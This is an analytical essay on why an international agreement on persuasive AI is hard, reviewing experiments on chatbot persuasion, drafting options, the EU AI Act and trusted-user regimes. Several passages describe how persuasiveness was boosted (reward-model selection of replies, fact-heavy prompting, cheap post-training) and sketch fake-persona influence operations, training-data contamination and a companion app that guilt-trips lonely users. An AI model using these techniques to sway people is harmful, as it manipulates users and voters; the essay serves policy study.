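# Obstacles to an International Agreement on Persuasive AI

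## Persuasive AI, its measured strength and the idea of a ban

Persuasive AI systems are artificial intelligence systems that change people's beliefs, attitudes or behavior. Some are built for that purpose, such as a chatbot that a campaign sets up to win votes. Others persuade as a side effect. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced after long conversations with LaMDA, a language model the company had trained for dialogue, that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) discusses the case and defines AI persuasion, without reference to intent, as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. A more ordinary example is the ranking system of a video service that gets a viewer to start one more episode.

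Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. It influences people through deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness, rather than through reasons they could assess. A companion app that tells a lonely user it will suffer if she logs off is manipulating her, whereas reminding her that she has an early train is only persuasion. Not every published definition separates the two. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on testing models for dangerous abilities, counts any significant shift of opinion as both successful persuasion and successful manipulation. A treaty that used such wording would cover honest argument as well as manipulation.

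An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion in a target population. In a familiar form, employees in an office abroad write posts for social media accounts that pose as local residents and attack some policy. Influence operations are much older than AI, and many uses of persuasive AI don't involve states. An international agreement would mainly target governments' use of AI to shift opinion in other countries, though it might have to cover much more than that to be effective.

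### Burtell and Woodside's argument

Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, both at Yale when they wrote, considered a ban alongside three other responses: making AI agents identify themselves, making them truthful, and legal remedies such as liability. They granted that a successful ban would avoid all the problems they had described. Their doubts take up less than a page, and the reasoning goes like this:

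1. The internet crosses borders, and few countries have the means to restrict traffic from abroad. China is a partial exception.
2. National rules might therefore fail against foreign persuaders, especially those who run disinformation campaigns.
3. Protection could thus require an international rule.
4. An international rule might leave powerful systems with a few governments or companies that seem responsible. But many countries would be unlikely to accept one another as trusted users.
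5. A moratorium that bound everyone could get round this difficulty, provided that it came with strong enforcement.
6. Even then it would meet other problems. Almost anything can persuade somebody, so the ban would either cover a large share of AI or leave large gaps. It would cost a great deal in lost uses. And anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it or a thief has taken it.

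The point about copying comes from a later part of their paper, on proliferation, where they present it as an obstacle to any regulation in this area. They word most of the rest cautiously. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which they cover in half a sentence with no examples.

Unlike a ban, a trusted-user regime would let a few approved governments or companies keep persuasive AI while denying it to everyone else. This would preserve useful applications, such as a health service chatbot that persuades smokers to quit. But somebody would have to decide who is approved, an approved government could use its system against a rival, and an excluded government would have a reason to build its own in secret.

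Under a universal moratorium, every state stops developing or using persuasive AI for a period, so nobody has to decide which governments deserve an exemption. Each government must still believe that the others have really stopped, because a state that kept a hidden system while its rivals gave theirs up would be the only one able to use persuasive AI. The temptation to cheat depends on how persuasive these systems are. If chatbots barely change anyone's mind, cheating gains little and few governments would bother to negotiate in the first place. If chatbots can swing elections, a promise to abstain needs very strong backing. Burtell and Woodside wrote in March 2023, before large experiments had measured how persuasive chatbots are.

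### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, participants held discussions with one of 19 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

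Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns (nine minutes on average) with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points therefore means that average agreement ended ten points higher than in the control group. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides, and confusing the two would badly mislead anyone estimating the effect on votes.

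The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversation accounted for a good part of that. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers then asked what would increase the effect, which matters for who could build a strong persuader. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that changes how a finished model behaves, can do more for far less money. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers took them to be equal in size. Their fitted curve predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold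 increase in computing power.

Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models themselves. They used 56,283 conversations, in which they had measured how far each participant's views moved, to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict that movement. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, went from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations had no measurable effect on persuasion.

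The team also tested eight instructions for the model, most drawn from theories of persuasion. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and invites the other person to reflect.

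Personalising messages had little effect in the experiments, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than one, even when the researchers trained models on participants' attitudes and demographic details. Burtell and Woodside had thought it could make AI far more persuasive. Earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no significant difference between GPT-4 messages written for a particular reader and generic ones, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear gain from customised messages in the United States. None of these studies tested a companion app with a year's knowledge of its user, the case that most worried Burtell and Woodside. But the results do suggest that a foreign government could get most of the persuasive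 effect of a single conversation without anyone's personal data.

The successful methods all supplied a large volume of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with roughly 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell at the same time. Across all conversations, 81% of claims passed an automated check that the team had validated against professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, only 62% of its claims passed, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that if an operator combined all the most persuasive choices, the effect would be 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

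The evidence goes against the idea that falsehoods make the models more persuasive. In one test, the researchers told a Llama model to make things up. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the senior authors, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The falsehoods more likely appear because a model made to produce many claims starts to run out of true ones.

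A second group, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, had chatbots in three countries argue for a candidate the participant did not favour, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the United States, pro-Trump chatbots talked to Harris voters and pro-Harris chatbots talked to Trump voters before the 2024 presidential election. Science News reported that participants in all three countries moved toward the candidate they had liked less. This result adds evidence that matters to governments, because a vote for president is harder to change than an opinion on a policy the participant may hardly have thought about. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, Vargiu and Nai (2025) stress that the chatbots' facts were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

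### Chatbots against human experts

A government that wants to sway foreign opinion can already hire people to do it, so what AI adds depends on how persuasive it is compared with them. Early systems could not match professional debaters. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with humans again between October 2025 and May 2026, using 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

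The researchers took care to give the humans a fair chance. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept the top tenth. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, let them choose the ten policy positions everyone would argue, and paid them to research beforehand. They also hired professional canvassers at £140 an hour. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

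| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, picked at random | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues 7 days ahead; about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
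| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual human in the two studies reached an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

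The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The advantage therefore seems to lie in the quantity of argument. But even a slowed-down system that only ties with a champion debater is a concern, because an operator can copy it a million times.

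Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. They were mostly unable to assess the reasons they heard, even though offering checkable reasons looks like the opposite of manipulation.

The last of the four experiments measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions about large donations or votes from such a small stake.

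In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Among the 2,782 people who rated the political issues again, five to ten months after the conversation, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. The team preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, so its results deserve a little less confidence. Still, it covers a much longer period than earlier follow-ups in the field.

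### Reaching people outside a study

All of the large effects were measured in people who were paid to have a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, participants earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes on the exchange, whereas people at home can close the chat. Participants in the voter experiments in *Nature* also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a real political setting (Nature Asia, 2025). Expecting persuasion might have put them on guard or made them unusually willing to listen.

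A voter has to receive a message before they can accept it, but nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is built around this problem. In its two surveys, with about 10,400 participants, chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were roughly as persuasive as video appeals from human advocates, including real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. In the first survey, support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants rose by about 13 percentage points straight after either the chatbot or the video, and about 5 points of that remained after five weeks.

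The team then tried to get ordinary people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations. In a second attempt, they offered a dollar to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advert, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If one in twenty of those conversations led to a lasting change of mind, about 57,000 votes would change, enough to decide only a very close national election.

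Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and conventional adverts cost $100. This comparison should not carry much weight. For adverts, they assumed that the real-world effect would be 1% of the effect in the survey, which was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked. For the chatbot they assumed 100%, which they acknowledge may favour it. The experts' median guess for adverts was 14%, which would reduce the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same discount to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. Nobody knows the right discount for a chatbot, but adverts are cheaper under most plausible ones.

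The models have improved since. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven newer models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign adverts did. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, likewise reported that chatbots often beat television advertising in the *Science* and *Nature* experiments. These results update the acceptance half of Chen's framework but not the exposure half. Drawing on work by Tappin and by Nyhan and others, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that exposure may matter more to mass persuasion, because the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than how persuasive it is. AI, they note, does not obviously create more attention or make existing opinions easier to change. They add that a persuader must first get past whatever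 identity checks a platform uses.

Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to offer little protection. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others, and it was equally persuasive either way.

However, the evidence has a large gap, because almost all of the experiments measure the effect of a single conversation or a handful of them. Burtell and Woodside were more concerned with systems that form ongoing relationships with users, and the researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, add to it or bore people. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 121 million people a day were already using the main chatbots in March 2025. An operator who could give a political slant to an assistant that people already use every day would not need to buy adverts to start conversations with them.

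### What a government could infer

A government would be right to conclude from this evidence that AI can replace the people it might otherwise pay to argue online. The human staff were less persuasive than the AI, and they cost more. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 in wages, while Chen and colleagues paid around five cents per conversation to run their chatbot.

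The effect of a conversation with such a system is moderate on the day, falls by more than half within about a month in most measurements, and is nearly gone within a year. This does not show that the system can convert a foreign population. But a campaign in the last fortnight before a referendum would catch the effect near its height, and the result would stand even after voters' opinions drifted back. This threat is narrower than mass brainwashing but more awkward for an agreement, because the damage could be done before anyone had proved that an operation existed.

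Developing persuasive AI costs little compared with getting it in front of people. In a pessimistic scenario from 2021, authoritarian governments would within five years be spending about $100 million a year on basic research into AI propaganda, and billions on producing and spreading it. The research figure now looks higher than necessary. Chen and colleagues could get a participant on Prolific to talk to a chatbot for $2.39, everything included. At that price, the 56,283 conversations behind the 2025 reward model would cost about $135,000. This rough estimate leaves out salaries and computing, but almost any state could afford even ten times as much if it started from a model it had downloaded for free.

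A state whose companies run widely used assistants or social platforms has a ready-made audience abroad, or at least its rivals will suspect that it does. Under a moratorium, it would give up more than a state that has to pay for access or use fake accounts to reach people abroad, and would find it harder to convince others that it had given anything up.

The modest size of the effects both helps and hinders an agreement. A state that cheats gains only a limited and short-lived advantage, which makes abstaining easier to accept. But cheating also requires few resources, and governments that expect only limited harm from a violation will not readily open their laboratories to inspectors or threaten sanctions to prevent one. Burtell and Woodside made strong enforcement the condition for a moratorium. On present evidence, the danger is probably large enough for governments to want an agreement,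 but it may be too small for them to accept the burdens of enforcing it. Firm evidence that repeated conversations have a lasting cumulative effect would change that judgement more than a further gain in the persuasiveness of a single conversation.

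## Deciding what the agreement would prohibit

A missile treaty can specify a range and a payload. Persuasion is harder to define because it is an effect on a listener, and almost anything can have that effect on somebody. Burtell and Woodside give the example of the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants around the world in the hope that people who like the food will think better of Thailand. Few would call this propaganda, but its purpose is to change foreign opinion, so a ban on every way of changing minds would cover it.

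AI models lack some of the non-verbal means of influence that people have, such as opening a restaurant, but Burtell and Woodside expect more general models to gain others. Recommendation systems already persuade without words, through the order in which they show things. The drafters have to decide first how much of this to cover, because inspectors need to know what to look for and a government that accuses another needs to know what counts as a violation.

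A prohibition could depend on how persuasive a model is, how its developers trained it, which techniques it uses, or who uses it on whom.

### A limit on measured persuasiveness

> No party shall develop or operate a model that shifts average agreement by more than ten points in the agreed test conversation.

Applying this clause would not require anyone to judge motives or tactics. Researchers already know how to run such a test, and the ten-point threshold has some logic because it is just above the 9.9 points that the best human persuader achieved in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

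A ten-point limit would also outlaw leading general-purpose commercial chatbots, which averaged about 13 points in the same experiments, for an ability that their makers may never have sought. A 15-point limit would allow these chatbots, but it would also allow any influence operation that used them.

The score also depends on more than the model. By the averages from the 2025 experiments, the same models would pass the test when simply told to persuade (8.3 points) and fail it when told to supply facts (10.6). A government could submit a system that gives short answers, then lengthen them after the inspectors had left. It could also post-train the model later, which costs little and can add several points. And a test of one conversation would not measure the influence that a companion app builds up over a year.

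Regulators and companies have mostly treated persuasive ability as a reason for precautions, without setting a numerical limit on it. The EU's main text on the subject is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, then add safeguards and reassess until the risk is acceptable. The code describes harmful manipulation in terms of distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, but it doesn't set a score above which a model is too persuasive.

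Signatories are still working out how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. This was one of the topics at the third meeting of their taskforce, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report by the digital policy project CADE.

Two leading developers have moved in opposite directions on whether their safety frameworks should cover persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four categories to track. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 revision and said it would handle the problem by investigating misuse and through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold was a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs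 and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

A threshold this loose can work inside a company, where crossing it leads to a review and perhaps more safeguards. It would work badly in a treaty that required a state to give up its model, because each government would apply it leniently to itself.

### A ban on training to persuade

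> No party shall train a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour, using measurements of such changes.

This clause would prohibit a deliberate act, so it mostly wouldn't cover general assistants. The act leaves evidence, such as datasets, payments to participants and staff who remember the project. The clause seems to cover the post-training experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

It fits less well on a close reading. Their reward model only chose among replies that the chatbot had drafted, so a lawyer could argue that nobody had trained anything to persuade. The drafters could extend the clause to models that predict persuasion, but these also have defensive uses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposes training language models to recognise manipulative text so that developers can filter it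 out. A developer could use the same classifier to pick the most manipulative of a dozen drafts.

A system can also become persuasive through training for something else. Burtell and Woodside discuss Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft and had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its designers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation, and they reported an average of 23 turns per session, compared with nine when people text one another. The clause would ban a great many consumer apps if staying in a conversation counts as behaviour, but if it doesn't, companion apps may learn to keep users talking and then begin to influence their politics.

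An operator may not need to train a model. Anyone can download a capable one, tell it to argue for a position with plenty of facts, and get much of the persuasive effect without breaking a clause that restricts training.

### A ban on manipulative techniques

> No party shall operate an AI system that changes people's beliefs or behaviour by deceiving them or by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement.

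This wording is appealing because it covers what most people find objectionable about persuasive AI and leaves honest argument alone. It relies on the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, which has a long history in philosophy. El-Sayed and colleagues define both as AI output likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does so by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

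In a related account, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) follows earlier philosophers in describing rational persuasion as argument that anyone can inspect, and manipulation as hidden influence. Someone given good reasons understands why her view changed and can endorse the change, while a person who discovers that he was manipulated feels "played".

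El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations mix the two. A message that gives the correct opening hours of a polling station is clearly rational persuasion, and a cloned voice that begs a grandmother for money is clearly manipulation. But the fitness coach in their example cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. A treaty body would have to decide how much shaming makes such advice a violation.

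Jones and Bergen raise a harder case, the selective use of facts. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter thirty true statements about the costs of a policy and none about its benefits. She can check every statement and still be misled. A ban that ignored selection would permit most skilled propaganda, but one that covered it would forbid nearly all advocacy, including a barrister's closing speech. Jones and Bergen think there may be "no bright line" here. They add that whether the distinction holds up may be an empirical question, which researchers could study by trying to build classifiers for the two kinds of argument.

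Wording is similarly hard to regulate. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, so "one patient in ten dies" frightens them more than "nine in ten survive". The two phrases report the same fact, and a doctor has to choose one. A drafter also cannot treat every appeal to emotion as manipulation, since fear of a dangerous disease is a good reason to get vaccinated.

Even a clear prohibition would still allow a lot of effective persuasion. The chatbots in the 2025 experiments persuaded mainly by supplying information, and making things up did not make them more persuasive. An operator could therefore probably give up deliberate lies without losing much persuasive power, though it would still have to deal with accidental false claims.

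### How the EU applies that distinction

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the best available test of such a clause, because it has been law since February 2025. It bans systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Four conditions must hold together, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out:

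1. Somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

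In the Commission's reading, a system can break the rule even if nobody intended the manipulation, because it learned manipulative behavior from its training data or because people's ratings during training rewarded that behavior. Because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

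The harm condition excludes much of what a reader might expect the ban to cover. The Commission's example of psychological harm is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. A companion app that uses a humanlike design to keep people more engaged, but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, stays legal. So does a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because their discomfort is temporary and their health improves. These results are sensible for consumer protection, but they mean that a technique's legality depends on a forecast of its consequences.

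Political persuasion fits this scheme badly. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and adds that broader harm to society may accompany them. Somebody who changes her mind about a trade agreement has suffered none of the four. The Commission's factors for judging whether harm is significant include how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The number of people affected would make the harm from an influence operation seem more significant. But the effect of a political conversation mostly fades within a year, so the harm from a campaign that swung a referendum might seem brief, even though the result could last for decades.

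*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues more broadly that EU rules focus on identifiable harm to individuals and so miss effects that build up through repetition and scale, often from practices that are each lawful. It does not claim to have measured these effects on trade, and it acknowledges that they would be hard to attribute to one company. But influence operations have this kind of cumulative effect, since a million slight shifts of opinion may matter a great deal even if no single person could prove in court that she was harmed.

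The exclusions matter even more for a treaty. The AI Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. An intelligence service could therefore run a persuasive system for such purposes without coming under Article 5. The Act also excludes research and development before a product reaches the market. The Commission says developers may experiment at that stage with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product.

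Both exclusions make sense in a law about products, but in an international agreement they would exempt the governments it was meant to restrain. They would also let those governments develop any system without limits until they used it.

### A ban on covert use abroad

> No party shall use AI systems, or sponsor their use, to influence political opinion in another state while concealing its own role.

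This comes closest to what governments fear. It leaves commerce and domestic health campaigns alone and does not require a theory of manipulation. It also provokes fewer of the free-speech objections that democracies have raised against propaganda treaties, because governments could still say what they like under their own names. The Thai government, for example, could still support Thai restaurants if it did not hide its support.

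A government could get around a ban on covert persuasion by persuading openly. It could announce that its national AI assistant reflects the country's values, offer it free abroad, and have it present every dispute from the government's point of view. The government would be concealing nothing, and users would have chosen the assistant themselves.

A state can also influence AI systems that other people run. *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (Mako, 2026) describes Russian networks that have published millions of low-quality articles for AI developers to collect as training data, so that Western chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin arguments. A state that did this by hand would not be using an AI system. The chatbot companies would not be acting for the state, and might not know their chatbots were repeating its arguments. The drafters could ban contaminating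 training data, but they would then have to distinguish contamination from ordinary publishing in large volumes.

Mako also reports that one in four of the foreign disinformation operations that the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools, and he expects the share to grow sharply. A clause limited to AI would not have covered the other three-quarters, but removing that limit would turn the agreement into a general treaty on propaganda.

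The wording also does not address governments that use persuasive AI on their own citizens. This would make it easier for authoritarian states to sign, but many people in those states have more to fear from their own government's chatbots than from a foreign government's.

### Six systems tested against the four clauses

In this invented example, the agreement aims to stop states from secretly shaping political opinion abroad. The systems below show how the clauses differ. Their test scores are also invented, but none exceeds the highest that researchers have measured.

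- A general assistant from a large company scores 13 points when a tester tells it to persuade. Its developers did not train it for persuasion.
- An advertising model writes one-line shoe adverts. Its developers trained it on records of what people bought, and it scores one point.
- A health ministry's vaccine chatbot cites its sources and says who runs it. The ministry trained it on conversations in which hesitant parents changed their minds. It scores 11.
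- A companion app learned to maximise time in conversation, and it tells lonely users that it will suffer if they leave. Its home government has secretly asked the company to make it disparage one candidate in a foreign election. It scores only 7, because its influence takes months to build.
- A state broadcaster's translation tool puts one-sided news programmes into forty languages under the broadcaster's own logo. It cannot hold a conversation, so it has no score.
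- A network of fake personas poses as local voters in another country. A security service runs it on a downloaded model that it has instructed but not trained. It scores 8.

Given the stated aim, the agreement should ban the companion app and the fake personas and allow the rest.

| System | Right answer | Persuasiveness limit | Training ban | Technique ban | Covert-use ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
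| General assistant | Allow | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advertising model | Allow | Allowed | Wrongly caught | Disputed | Allowed |
| Vaccine chatbot | Allow | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Allowed | Allowed |
| Companion app | Ban | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Translation tool | Allow | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed |
| Fake personas | Ban | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
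| Errors | | 2 wrongly caught, 2 missed | 2 wrongly caught, 1 missed | 2 disputed | None |

The limit on persuasiveness does worst, getting four of the six cases wrong. It catches the vaccine chatbot and misses both of the systems the agreement is supposed to stop. The two entries under the technique ban are disputed because of the problem of selection and emphasis, since adverts and one-sided news programmes both leave things out. The technique ban would also miss the fake personas if the drafters added the EU's exclusion for national security, and its coverage of the companion app would be disputed if they added the EU's harm condition.

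The covert-use ban's perfect score overstates how well the ban would work. The ban prohibits the same conduct that the example is meant to stop, and the example reveals who is behind each system. A real investigator would see neither the secret request to the company nor the security service behind the personas. The ban would also fail if the facts changed slightly. If the company disparaged the candidate on its own initiative, no state would have broken the agreement, though voters would hear the same thing.

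Combining the four clauses doesn't solve the problem. A treaty that banned every system covered by at least one clause would ban both intended targets, but it would also ban three of the four harmless systems, and whether it covered the fourth would be disputed. A treaty that banned only systems covered by all four clauses would ban nothing on the list.

An inspector could apply the two worst-performing clauses by examining a model and its training records, but applying the two better ones requires knowing what somebody did with the model, to whom and why. Making the agreement more accurate therefore makes it harder to check. The covert-use ban is still the best starting point for an agreement aimed at influence operations, because the other three clauses would restrict many people who are no threat to anyone abroad.

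### What a wide ban would give up

A universal moratorium could cover development as well as use. That would lead the drafters back to limits on persuasiveness and training, which would deprive the public of some benefits.

The best-measured beneficial use of persuasive AI is reducing belief in conspiracy theories. In an experiment that *Science* published in 2024, Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Jones and Bergen note that the researchers partly credit the model's knowledge of obscure versions of each theory, because few human opponents would have the counterarguments ready. The same command of facts makes chatbots effective political persuaders, so a limit that removed their ability to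 persuade people politically would probably also remove their ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

Burtell and Woodside give the example of a doctor who urges a patient to exercise and may not see him again for months, while an AI system could check in as often as was useful. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly seek out such persuasion, as in weight-loss programmes and educational coaching. Charities would also lose a strong fundraiser, since Claude Opus 4.6 raised far more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

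Advertising involves the most money. Burtell and Woodside cite worldwide spending of more than $700 billion in 2021, or about 0.75% of the world economy. That figure doesn't measure how much the public benefits, and a ban on persuasive AI would not end advertising, because companies would go back to human copywriters and cruder ways of choosing an audience. The loss would be some fraction of the total, which governments could not easily estimate in advance. Still, the industry's size suggests how much opposition to expect. The EU has already accommodated advertisers in the preamble to its AI Act, which says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

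The obvious remedy is to exempt useful applications. How much an exemption would weaken the agreement depends on which clause it modifies. A ministry allowed to train a chatbot to discuss vaccines would learn how to change minds, and could use much of that skill to sway opinion on immigration or a neighbouring country's election. If advertising were exempt, the industry would keep staff, data and models that a government could borrow. An exemption for correcting conspiracy theories would need an official list of them, and governments would sometimes disagree about what belongs on it, because some hold official positions that others consider conspiracy theories. Research would also need an exemption, at least to measure how persuasive new models are, and a government could describe a secret programme as research.

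The agreement could narrow these gaps by requiring exempt systems to name their sponsor, keep to one subject and serve only the sponsor's own population. A system that met these conditions would still be capable of violating them, and a government that decided to break the agreement could change the system's instructions within minutes.

A ban on covert use abroad would need none of these exemptions, because it would not cover a vaccine chatbot or a shoe advert. A moratorium on development would need most of them, and somebody would have to approve each ministry, company and laboratory that wanted one. Burtell and Woodside thought a universal moratorium, if strongly enforced, might spare states from having to accept one another as trusted users. Approving exceptions would remove that advantage.

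## Why states do not accept one another as trusted users

Like a moratorium with exemptions, a trusted-user regime needs somebody to approve the users. Burtell and Woodside doubted that many countries would approve one another. To set up such a regime, states would have to settle who goes on the list and who decides, and give the governments left off it a reason to agree.

### Drawing up the list

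The simplest list of trusted users would name the countries that already lead in AI, chiefly the United States and China. Those two would then have to approve each other, though each fears the other's influence operations most.

The drafters could instead set a test, such as requiring that a trusted user has not run a covert influence operation abroad in the past ten years. That would rule out the United States, China and Russia. The countries with the most capable developers would not sign an agreement that made them give up their systems while Norway, say, kept its own.

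Members could also vote on each candidate. If five governments each had to accept the other four, the list would need 20 separate approvals. Even if each approval were 90% likely and independent of the rest, the chance of getting all 20 would be about 12%. Majority voting would make approval easier, but it might admit a government's worst enemy over that government's objections.

Approving companies rather than governments would not avoid the problem. A company must obey the government of the country it operates from, and some companies sell influence operations to governments. A private contractor handled the American military's campaign against China's Covid vaccine, and GoLaxy, a Chinese firm at the centre of a large leak in 2025, describes itself as a private enterprise.

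### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known treaty with a list of this kind is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Almost every other state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

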